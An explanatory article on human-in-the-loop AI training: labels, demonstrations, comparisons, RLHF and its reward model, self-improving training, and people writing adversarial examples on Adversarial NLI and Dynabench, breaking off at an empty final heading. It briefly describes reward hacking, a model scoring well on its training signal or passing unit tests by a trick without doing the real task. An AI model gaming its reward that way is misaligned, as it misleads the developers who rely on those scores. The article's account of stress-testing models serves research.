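# Human-in-the-loop AI: adversarial human data, human feedback and learning without people

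## What people contribute to training, and what learning without them means

Human-in-the-loop AI is the practice of building and improving AI systems with a steady supply of examples, corrections or judgements from people. For language models, which read and write text, people mostly supply judgements by indicating which of a model's outputs are better. They can also write inputs to find the model's mistakes. In dynamic adversarial data collection, the organised form of this search, people write examples meant to fool a model, other people check them, developers retrain the model on them, and the cycle repeats. Dynabench, a web platform that opened in 2020, let the public take part. In a rival approach that has since become prominent, a model learns largely without people, from automatic checks, problems it sets itself or the judgements of other models.

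### Training, fine-tuning, labels and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers feed it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the parameters to shrink the gap. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A pretrained model has learned a lot about language and facts, but it only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on examples that developers have picked for a purpose, such as teaching the model to answer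 questions.

A label is the right answer that a person attaches to an example. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to score models, usually by the share a model gets right. The score is only as reliable as the labels, and it covers only the kinds of examples that the benchmark's makers thought to include.

### Five forms of human input

People contribute to training in five forms: labels (the oldest), demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and adversarial examples. Natural language inference, a standard task in the field, can show how they differ. The model reads a paragraph and a sentence and decides whether the sentence follows from the paragraph. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) worded the three possible answers for their annotators as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither. One of their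 paragraphs explains that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. The sentence to test is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

To label this example, a person reads both texts and records "definitely incorrect". The label contains the verdict and no reason for it.

A demonstration is a complete response of the kind the model should give. Here a person might write, "No, the paragraph contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones, so they cannot be good for both." Fine-tuning then raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that text. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for optimal behaviour that does not depend on anything the model has done. Labels don't depend on the model's behaviour either, so people can produce both before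 any model exists.

Comparisons require a model to write two answers, from which a person picks the better one. For example, both answers might give the right verdict, one with the right reason and the other with an irrelevant remark about swords. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, but the person only has to recognise a good answer, not write one.

Corrections also begin from something the model has produced. Suppose it answers "definitely correct". A person can rewrite the answer, or can write a critique ("the paragraph contrasts the two kinds of weapon") and leave the rewriting to the model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early procedure for using critiques. A person comments on an output, the model generates several revisions based on the comment, a scoring function selects the revision that best incorporates it, and developers fine-tune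 the model on the selected revisions. The procedure depended heavily on model size. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, succeeded 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7% of the time. Early studies trained only on the revised text. Later ones keep the critique in the training example, so that the model learns how a critique leads to a revision. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model trained this way may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

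The melee sentence is an adversarial example. Nie and colleagues gave a paid online worker the paragraph and the target label "definitely incorrect" and asked for a sentence that would mislead their model. The sentence did mislead the model, which classified it as following from the paragraph. Three other people then checked the label; two agreed with the worker and one chose "neither". An adversarial example thus includes an ordinary label, but its writer also chooses the question, aiming it at a weakness of a particular model. For the other four forms, the question usually comes from a dataset or users.

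This difference may be why adversarial examples fit awkwardly into general classifications of feedback. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, sorts human feedback into evaluative (which includes comparisons), corrective, guidance (which includes demonstrations) and implicit (gathered unobtrusively from ordinary use). All four concern how the system behaved or should behave, whereas someone who writes an adversarial example is choosing where to look for failures.

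*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formally compares how much each form of feedback reveals about a person's standards. It treats those standards as an unknown scoring rule, a weighted sum of features of behaviour, and works out which weights remain possible after each kind of feedback. Comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections. They reveal more than corrections because a person can compare any two courses of behaviour, whereas a correction relates only two that start from the same situation. The result has limited relevance to language models, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt (the text a user gives the model), which is the same starting situation, and because the proof assumes that every comparison is free of error.

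### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

Comparisons are important because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards outputs that a second model predicts people would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score, and its parameters shift so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Ordinarily the environment supplies the score, as a video game does. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced this score with a person's preferences between short clips of behaviour. In their interface, the rater chose the left or the right clip, or pressed "up" for a tie and "down" for "can't tell", as Shi (2026) describes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*.

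The version that became standard for language models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. At OpenAI, they started from GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human input, beginning with demonstrations of how to respond to prompts. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a training set of about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations produced a model that could follow instructions tolerably well. RLHF proper starts from that model.

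First, the model samples at least two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses between them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers and asked for a ranking, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one because a ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. They collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

Developers then fit a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

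P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. In the melee weapons example, suppose the untested reward model gives 2.0 to answer A, which has the right reason, and 0.5 to answer B, which has the irrelevant remark. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The training error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the error is 0.20 and training barely changes the scores. If the person picks B, the error is 1.70, and training pushes B's score up and A's down about four and a half times as strongly as it would have pushed them the other way had the person picked A. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle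 where they best reproduce the choices as a whole.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the person. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are only estimates, however, and they are least dependable for answers unlike those that people compared. A model that trains against them without restraint can drift into reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity that training maximises is, on average,

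r(x, y) − β · log(p_new(y given x) / p_start(y given x)),

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives only answers A and B, each half the time. A little calculus shows that the best trained model gives A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/β)). With the scores above and β at 1, that is 82%. With β at 0.5 it is 95%, and with β at 0.1 the model practically never gives B again. A weak penalty thus turns a moderate preference into a near-absolute rule, which is harmless if the scores are right and costly if they are not.

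### InstructGPT and the spread of the method

The result that made RLHF popular comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who tested models that are now several generations old. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (give or take 3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. On tasks where answers should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias, and RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks until the team mixed pretraining text back in.

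Contractors from the team that supplied the training data also did much of the judging, so the results call for caution. But a separate group that supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time, only slightly less often than the 72.4% for contractors whose data had trained them. Training contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy.

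Another comparison in the same work helps explain why the use of human judgements grew relative to labels. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each of two large compilations of public datasets, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Public datasets tend to contain tasks whose answers are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, whereas about 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, which includes requests that have no correct label, such as one for a short story.

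OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, and other developers followed. RLHF no longer dominates as it did in 2023. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes it as "just one piece of post-training", which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Post-training also includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparison with a known answer. RLHF has not disappeared, however. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, though such data can now come from models as well as people.

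### What counts as learning without people

Autonomous learning is training that runs without continuing human labels, corrections or judgements, although people built the starting model and the checks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement in nearly the same way, as a process that people "only bootstrap". The training loop may use outside components such as automatic checkers, teacher models or reward models, provided that it needs no further annotation or manual correction once it is running. Each round must also build on the results of earlier ones, so a single automatic training run would count as autonomous learning but not as self-improvement in the paper's sense.

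The most important word in this definition is "continuing", and some cases are borderline. Suppose a programmer writes a thousand unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check its output, and then leaves a model to train against them. The training is autonomous, even though every test records a judgement the programmer made in advance. If the programmer comes back, notices that the model passes some tests by a trick and writes new ones to stop it, a person is again correcting the model.

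RLHF is hard to classify for a different reason. Its last step needs no people, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used there had no human labels. That step alone would count as autonomous, but the whole procedure does not, because the reward model depends on people's choices among the model's own outputs, and developers can collect new choices as the model changes. A sensible rule is to look at the whole procedure and ask whether people have to react to the model's outputs, as they do in RLHF but not with the thousand unit tests.

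In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without any human-written tasks. The model invented programming problems and solved them, and a program that executes code checked both the problems and the solutions. They compare this to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned by playing against itself. The training loops are similar, but AlphaZero started from random play, whereas the models in *Absolute Zero* had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. The benefit also depended on the starting model. The same loop raised the average score on coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B Coder, a model specialised in code, and by 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size. People also chose the kinds of problem and wrote the rule that rewards a problem for being neither trivial nor impossible. Autonomy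 is therefore a matter of degree, and it is useful to know which human contributions a system received before training and which it still needs during training.

Researchers disagree about what people should keep contributing to training. Nie and colleagues think that people should keep attacking the model indefinitely, because each round yields a stronger model and a harder test. The case for having people mainly judge answers is that recognising a good answer takes less skill than writing one or devising an input that fools the model, and that much of what users want has no answer key. Yang and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, would have systems learn from checks and from their own experience. They argue that expert labour is scarce and expensive, and that once a model matches its supervisors in some field, their feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve it.

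## How people are set to fool a model, and how Dynabench worked

Researchers who want people to keep attacking models argue that a fixed benchmark goes out of date and that a model can score well on it for the wrong reasons. They expect to learn more from people who are trying to make the model fail, and to get better training examples from them.

### The case against fixed tests

Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the post that launched the platform, models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about six years to overtake them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, they took about one year. Researchers then have to build a replacement,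 and it is difficult to make one hard enough to stay useful but not so hard that every model fails. Saturation now matters outside research too. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that benchmarks feed into regulatory decisions, including some under the EU's AI Act, and that regulators need stable measures.

A high score can also come from an annotation artifact, an accidental pattern in a dataset that lets a model guess the label without doing the task. Nie and colleagues recount that in an early dataset of questions about pictures, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions beginning "how many", so a model could do fairly well without the pictures. Inference datasets such as SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, have a similar weakness. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's sentences to fit a given label, and people often use "not" or "never" when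 writing a sentence to contradict a passage. When Nie and colleagues trained a model on the written sentences without the passages, it still got 71% of SNLI right, compared with about 33% for guessing.

People can find such shortcuts and write examples that exploit them. If a model has learned to associate "not" with contradiction, a writer can produce a contradiction without the word. Adding this example to the training data, which lacked examples of this kind, makes the shortcut less useful. The writers then look for another weakness, and they can continue as long as the model has a bias to exploit.

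Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, also argue that a model's worst performance is much more interesting than its average, because the worst case is what matters once a system does critical work among people. Suppose a filter catches 99 of every 100 abusive posts in a test. Someone who finds a wording that gets past it can post that wording a thousand times, but the test score won't reflect this because the wording appeared in the test at most once. Meta AI compares a fixed benchmark to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and an attack by people to an oral exam with unexpected questions. It proposes judging models by how often they make mistakes when people try to fool them. The argument is most convincing for systems whose users have a motive to beat them, such as abuse filters.

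### Earlier contests

Researchers were asking people to fool models before Dynabench. Kiela and colleagues list among its forerunners *Beat the Machine* (2015), in which Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged people to find a predictive model's "unknown unknowns", failures that its developers did not know to look for. In 2017 Ettinger and colleagues borrowed a contest format from computer security for *Build It Break It: The Language Edition*, in which "breakers" tried to make the builders' language systems fail.

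Zhilin Yang and colleagues (2017) designed Mechanical Turker Descent, a game in which crowdworkers competed to train language-learning agents over several rounds. Dinan and colleagues (2019) then applied the cycle of attack and retraining to dialogue safety, where a classifier has to detect offensive messages in a conversation. Nie and colleagues credit them with showing that the cycle makes such classifiers more robust. Two of those researchers, Dinan and Weston, also worked on Adversarial NLI, which applied the cycle to natural language inference and produced 169,265 examples in three rounds.

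### One round of Adversarial NLI, step by step

Each round begins with a "model in the loop", whose answers the writers see while they try to fool it. In round 1 this was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Nie and colleagues had fine-tuned it on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources.

The writers were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker received a context and a target label, and had to write a sentence for which that label was correct. In round 1, the contexts were Wikipedia passages of 250 to 600 characters. The sentence about melee weapons was one worker's attempt at a "definitely incorrect" sentence.

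The model classifies the sentence at once and shows the worker the probability it assigns to each of the three labels, so a worker whose attempt fails can see how close it came and adjust the wording. If the model answers correctly, the worker writes another sentence for the same passage and label, with up to five tries in round 1 and ten in later rounds. If the model answers wrongly, the worker stops and explains what probably misled it. For the melee sentence, the worker explained that such weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged".

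When the writer and the model disagree, the writer may be the one who is wrong, so two other people label the example. If both agree with the writer, the example counts as a verified model error. If only one does, a third person breaks the tie. The melee sentence needed this third vote. If two verifiers agree on a different label, that label replaces the writer's, and the example can go into the training set but not the test set. If nobody agrees, the team discards the example.

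Workers earned a standard rate plus a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model and passed verification. Without verification, the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to write a sentence that doesn't fit its label. The team also raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

At the end of a round, the team divides the examples into training, development and test sets (a development set is held out from training and used to choose between versions of a model). The development and test sets contain only verified errors. The training set also contains the failed attacks, which only the writer has checked. Most examples are failed attacks, since the models got only 18.5% of all submitted examples wrong even before verification. The team then trains a new model on the enlarged collection, and writers try to fool that model in the next round.

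For rounds 2 and 3, the team switched to RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, and trained several copies from different random starting points. Workers faced a randomly chosen copy on each try, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

Models can also learn the habits of particular writers. To limit this, Nie and colleagues put some workers' examples only in the test set. The final models scored three to five points lower on these examples than on the test set as a whole. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it is consistent with a small benefit from familiar writing styles.

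The quality checks were reassuring. Verifiers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as in SNLI and MultiNLI. A linguist examined 500 examples from each round's development set and judged only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable, although all the examples had already passed verification.

### How the rounds hardened

The main measure of difficulty is the verified model error rate, the share of submitted examples that the model got wrong and other people confirmed as correctly labelled. In round 3 the team added passages from news, fiction, how-to articles and transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates. The last column of the table therefore gives figures for that round's Wikipedia passages alone, which are the fairest comparison with rounds 1 and 2.

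| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before verification | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Verified model error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |
| Median seconds per verified example | 125 | 189 | 157 | 190 |

The verified error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2, but retraining on the first round's examples explains only part of the drop. Nie and colleagues had also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, added another inference dataset to the training data and doubled the number of tries. They also compared models on the round 1 test set, where BERT scored zero because the set consists of its own errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same data as BERT with no adversarial examples, got 48% right. Adding the other inference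 dataset raised this to 54%, and adding the round 1 training examples raised it to 69%. Much of the improvement therefore came from starting with a better model.

In round 3 the overall error rate rose slightly because of the new sources, but on Wikipedia passages it fell again, to 6.9%. The evidence from time is weaker. The mean time per verified error fell from 355 to 284 seconds in round 3, and even on Wikipedia passages it stayed a little below its round 2 level, although Nie and colleagues report that both tries and time go up in later rounds. The number of tries on Wikipedia passages did increase.

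A verified error rate of 8% does not by itself show that the writers had found unusual weaknesses. The RoBERTa models of round 2 got about 9% of MultiNLI wrong when nobody was trying to fool them. The comparison is loose, since the Adversarial NLI passages are longer and the two datasets confirm their labels differently.

Better evidence comes from how models did on the collected errors. Each test example in rounds 2 and 3 had fooled one randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa. Models trained in the same way scored about 19% on the round 2 test and 20% on the round 3 test, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The writers had therefore found weaknesses common to that kind of model, since other copies should have answered most of the examples correctly if the errors came only from quirks of single copies. Even GPT-3, which was far larger and had not been used to collect the examples, did no better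 than chance on Adversarial NLI in 2020, according to Meta AI.

The writers' methods also changed over the rounds. In round 1, 38% of the development examples that the linguist examined depended on numbers, mostly dates and ages. One such sentence, from round 2, was "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", which is true because the 1978 horror film had a remake in 2004 and the worker was writing in 2019. By round 3, the share that depended on numbers had dropped to 10% or 17% (Nie and colleagues give both figures). The new sources probably explain part of the drop, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates. The share that required outside knowledge rose from 53% to 63%. For example, one worker wrote "The Lamppost was stationary" about a news report of a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost. A reader knows that lampposts don't move, but the model classified the sentence as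 neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect.

Adversarial collection reduced annotation artifacts, the patterns in writers' wording that give away the answer, but did not remove them. When Nie and colleagues trained a model on SNLI and MultiNLI with the passages hidden, it did no better than chance on the Adversarial NLI tests, so the artifacts in the older datasets did not help it there. When they added the Adversarial NLI training data, again with the passages hidden, the score rose to 50%, 46% and 43% on the three rounds, evidently because the adversarial writers had left artifacts of their own.

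A model given the passages scored only 49% on round 2 and 44% on round 3, hardly better than the model without them. To check whether their training data was at fault, Nie and colleagues trained a model on that data alone. It got about 86% of MultiNLI right, the same as BERT trained on much more data from SNLI and MultiNLI. They concluded that the tests were simply very hard for the models of the time.

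### What Dynabench added

Dynabench opened the procedure to the public. Facebook (now Meta) launched it on 24 September 2020. An undated announcement by MLCommons, the industry consortium that later took over the platform, gives the launch year as 2018, but this appears to be a mistake. The launch post is dated 2020, and Facebook AI (2021) marked the platform's first anniversary on 24 September 2021.

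Anyone with a web browser could choose a task, type an example and see the model's answer almost immediately. One task was sentiment analysis, in which the model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. Meta AI gives the example of a restaurant review in which a customer calls the tacos "to die for" and says it "stinks" not to be able to come back soon. The review is positive, but its wording might lead a model to classify it as negative.

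According to Kiela and colleagues, the site then showed the writer the probability of each possible answer, and an "inspect model" option estimated how much each word had contributed to the result. The writer could then explain why the label was right and why the model had been, or might have been, fooled. Other people checked the examples before the organisers released them as open data. Task organisers could also bring in paid crowdworkers, who used the same system as the volunteers. When newer models could handle most or all of the examples that had fooled earlier ones, a new round could begin with them in the loop.

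The platform started with four tasks, all in English:

| Task | What the model has to do | Rounds | Examples | Verified model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Decide whether a sentence follows from a passage | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | Find the words in a passage that answer a question | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | Classify a text as positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
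| Hate speech detection | Decide whether a text expresses hate against a protected group | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Each task needed its own version of the procedure. Question answering has no short list of labels to compare, so the software measured how many words the model's answer shared with the writer's and counted the model as fooled if the overlap was too small. The first round of question answering came from *Beat the AI* (2020), an earlier project by Bartolo and colleagues.

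For sentiment analysis, the team compared two ways of getting good examples. Some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences generally differed a good deal from the originals and used more varied language than those written from scratch.

The hate speech team hired and trained analysts because online hate is too complex for casual workers to judge reliably. The team trained its first model on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. For about half of the entries in rounds 2 to 4, the analysts wrote a second version with the smallest change that would reverse the label. These pairs show where the model's boundary between hateful and acceptable text lies, and make it harder for a model to rely on the habits of a small group of writers. The error rate fell over the four rounds.

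Kiela and colleagues took the rates in the table as proof that language processing was "far from solved". They also warned against comparing tasks, because the tasks used different interfaces and models in the loop. The high rate for hate speech, for example, might be due to the use of trained analysts as much as to the difficulty of the task.

For natural language inference, Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 33.2%, whereas Nie and colleagues report 9.5% for the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which make up nearly all of the same data. Both groups count verified errors as a share of all examples, so the definition does not explain the gap. The fourth round, which Dynabench had just begun, does not explain it either, because the total on Dynabench is only 1,029 examples larger than Adversarial NLI. Even if all of these had been verified errors, the combined rate would be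 about 10%. The rate for the new round alone might be as high as 33.2%, but Kiela and colleagues do not say that they calculated it this way, and they give no other explanation. The 9.5% is the safer figure because Nie and colleagues break it down by round.

Early Dynabench was also limited to four tasks whose answers software can mark as right or wrong. This limit became more important as language models developed. Open-ended writing has no such answer, so it is unclear what would count as fooling the model. Kiela and colleagues suggested turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions, or asking the writer whether the output was good enough. The second suggestion is close to the human judgements used in RLHF.

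### From Dynatask to MLCommons

At first, each new task took the Dynabench team months of programming. On the platform's first anniversary, Facebook AI announced Dynatask, a feature that let other researchers set up their own tasks. As *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes, a researcher submitted a short proposal and, once an administrator approved it, wrote a small file listing the task's inputs, outputs and measures of success. The system then generated pages for writing and checking examples, and a leaderboard for comparing models. Putting a model in the loop was optional, and researchers found and paid their own crowdworkers.

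By the time of that paper, Thrush and colleagues counted 24 tasks, 559,229 examples and 436,922 checks of examples, by 5,595 crowdworkers. MLCommons later reported a little over 1,800 registered users. Paid workers therefore seem to have outnumbered the volunteers Meta had hoped to attract, though the two figures may count different groups at different times.

Some of the new tasks still had people try to fool models. One team collected questions about pictures that image models answered wrongly, and another collected hateful messages that used emoji. But researchers increasingly used Dynabench only for its leaderboards. A machine translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs ran on the platform without collecting any data there. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly the kind and amount of text a child might encounter, also hosted its leaderboards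 on Dynabench, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

Meta handed the platform to MLCommons, which is best known for its benchmarks of computer hardware. The old code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, now directs contributors to a new one at MLCommons. MLCommons later combined Dynabench with DataPerf, a set of competitions about choosing and improving training data, in one working group on data for machine learning.

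Under MLCommons, Dynabench was also used to collect people's preferences, without asking them to make the models fail. For a study called PRISM, engineers connected the platform to large language models and added a chat window and rating scales, according to MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used it to record what 1,500 people from 75 countries thought of the answers they received in 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. An Oxford-led project called HELP-MED later used the same tools.

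Dynabench's status in 2026 is uncertain. In January, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still listed it as the working group's platform. The group planned to add three tasks a year but was still looking for a "sustainable funding model". In July, Meta AI's *DynaBench* page still invited visitors to create and check examples. Neither page mentions a closure or a recent round of adversarial collection, so the platform may still exist but no longer be used for the adversarial collection Meta built it for.

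*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other systems that act in physical or simulated surroundings, calls Dynabench "the clearest precedent" for benchmarks that renew themselves. In the benchmarks the survey envisages, however, software would do much of what Dynabench's writers did, searching for a system's weaknesses and proposing new test cases.

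## Whether training on such examples helps beyond the attacks themselves

A model trained on examples that fooled its predecessor will usually do better on similar examples. It is harder to establish whether it also does better on inputs that nobody wrote to fool it. Extra training data of almost any kind can help, so researchers need a comparison with standard data collection, in which people write examples for the same task with no model to fool. They also need an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from a different source than the training data, because a model in use will receive inputs unlike those it trained on. Few studies have both. The relevant studies date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT, RoBERTa and other models of that period. These models were far smaller than today's language models, and researchers fine-tuned them for one task at a time.

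### Adversarial NLI

RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI got 31.1% of the combined Adversarial NLI tests right, slightly below chance. When Nie and colleagues added the adversarial training examples and a third inference dataset, the score rose to 53.7%. Scores on the older tests barely changed, staying at 92.6% on SNLI and rising from 90.8% to 91.0% on MultiNLI. Keeping the ordinary examples in the training set was probably necessary to maintain those scores. RoBERTa trained on the adversarial examples alone got only 83.5% of SNLI right, although that training set was also much smaller.

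The adversarial examples also helped when the total amount of training data stayed the same. In another comparison, Nie and colleagues replaced about a sixth of SNLI and MultiNLI with these examples. Scores on the three rounds' development sets rose by 25, 18 and 9 points, while scores on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by no more than a tenth of a point.

However, the models learned more about the attacks they had trained on than about attacks in general. Writers still fooled the retrained models in every round. BERT gives the fairest measure of how much carried over, because only the round 1 examples were chosen to fool it. With no adversarial training, BERT scored 28.8% on the round 3 test. Training on round 1 examples raised this to 29.3%, and adding round 2 examples raised it to 33.4%, which is what guessing would achieve. Adding round 3's own training examples raised it to 46.1%. Round 3's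 new sources may explain some of the difficulty.

Nie and colleagues also used "stress tests" from other researchers, each of which covers a single weakness. Adversarial training raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and its score on antonyms by four to five points. Its scores on spelling errors and on length hardly changed. Its score on negation rose by 0.3 points at most and its score on word overlap fell slightly, although Nie and colleagues list both among the tests that benefited. The only large gain was in numerical reasoning, which the writers in the first two rounds had often used to fool the models. This suggests that adversarial training helps on new tests mainly when they cover the same weakness.

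### Question answering and hate speech

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied how the strength of the model in the loop affects the data. Their task was to answer a question by highlighting words in a Wikipedia passage. They began with SQuAD, a Stanford dataset whose questions people had written without trying to fool a model. They then collected three new training sets of 10,000 questions that had each fooled a model, with one set for BiDAF, an older and weaker model, one for BERT and one for RoBERTa.

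They then trained new models on each set and, for comparison, on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's results as F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. DROP is a dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic, and its makers also had BiDAF in the loop. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google.

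| Trained on 10,000 questions | SQuAD | Questions that beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| that beat BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on any of the three adversarial sets helped RoBERTa a great deal with adversarial questions, but the stronger the model in the loop, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that this is because writers have to move further from ordinary questions to beat a stronger model. The questions written to beat the weakest model, BiDAF, were the most useful overall. They prepared RoBERTa for the hardest questions nearly as well as those that beat RoBERTa itself, and lowered its SQuAD score by only 2.8 points.

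Even this loss disappeared when the team combined the two kinds of training data. RoBERTa trained on all 87,599 SQuAD questions scored 86.3 on SQuAD and 26.7 on questions that had beaten RoBERTa. Adding the 10,000 training questions that had beaten RoBERTa raised these scores to 86.5 and 45.9.

By contrast, training BiDAF on questions it had answered wrongly, instead of on SQuAD, made it slightly worse at further questions of that kind and lowered its SQuAD score from 54.3 to 20.9. This suggests that adversarial examples help only models that are capable enough to learn from them.

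Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) reported larger gains in *Learning from the Worst*, their paper on a hate speech project run on Dynabench. The analysts' entries tricked the model 54.7% of the time in the first of four rounds and 27.7% of the time in the last. The team also tested its models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short cases that other researchers had designed after interviewing staff of non-governmental organisations. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. A commercial toxicity filter, the best of the earlier systems tested on HateCheck, had reached 77%.

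It is unclear how much of this was due to the attacks, because nobody collected a comparable set of entries without a model. In round 2, the team also gave the analysts a list of weaknesses known from earlier research, and the analysts began adding a version of each entry that reversed its label. They wrote these versions without seeing the model's answers, so half of the data from then on was not adversarial in the usual sense.

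Most of the improvement also came from round 2. A model trained only on round 2 entries scored 77.4 out of 100 on the round 3 test, compared with 47.7 for one trained only on round 1 entries. The share of entries that tricked the model fell from 54.7% to 34.3% to 27.8% over the first three rounds, and stayed there in round 4. But the analysts were getting better at the task, so the model may still have improved somewhat while the rate was flat.

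Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck is not fully independent of their data, because the weaknesses they list resemble those HateCheck tests for. They found 21 entries that match HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation. Training on round 1 also made the model label too much acceptable text as hateful. It identified 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases but only 67% of the acceptable ones, fewer than before the training. One reason may be that 65% of the round 1 entries were hateful. The final model recognised 93% of the acceptable cases.

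### A randomised comparison

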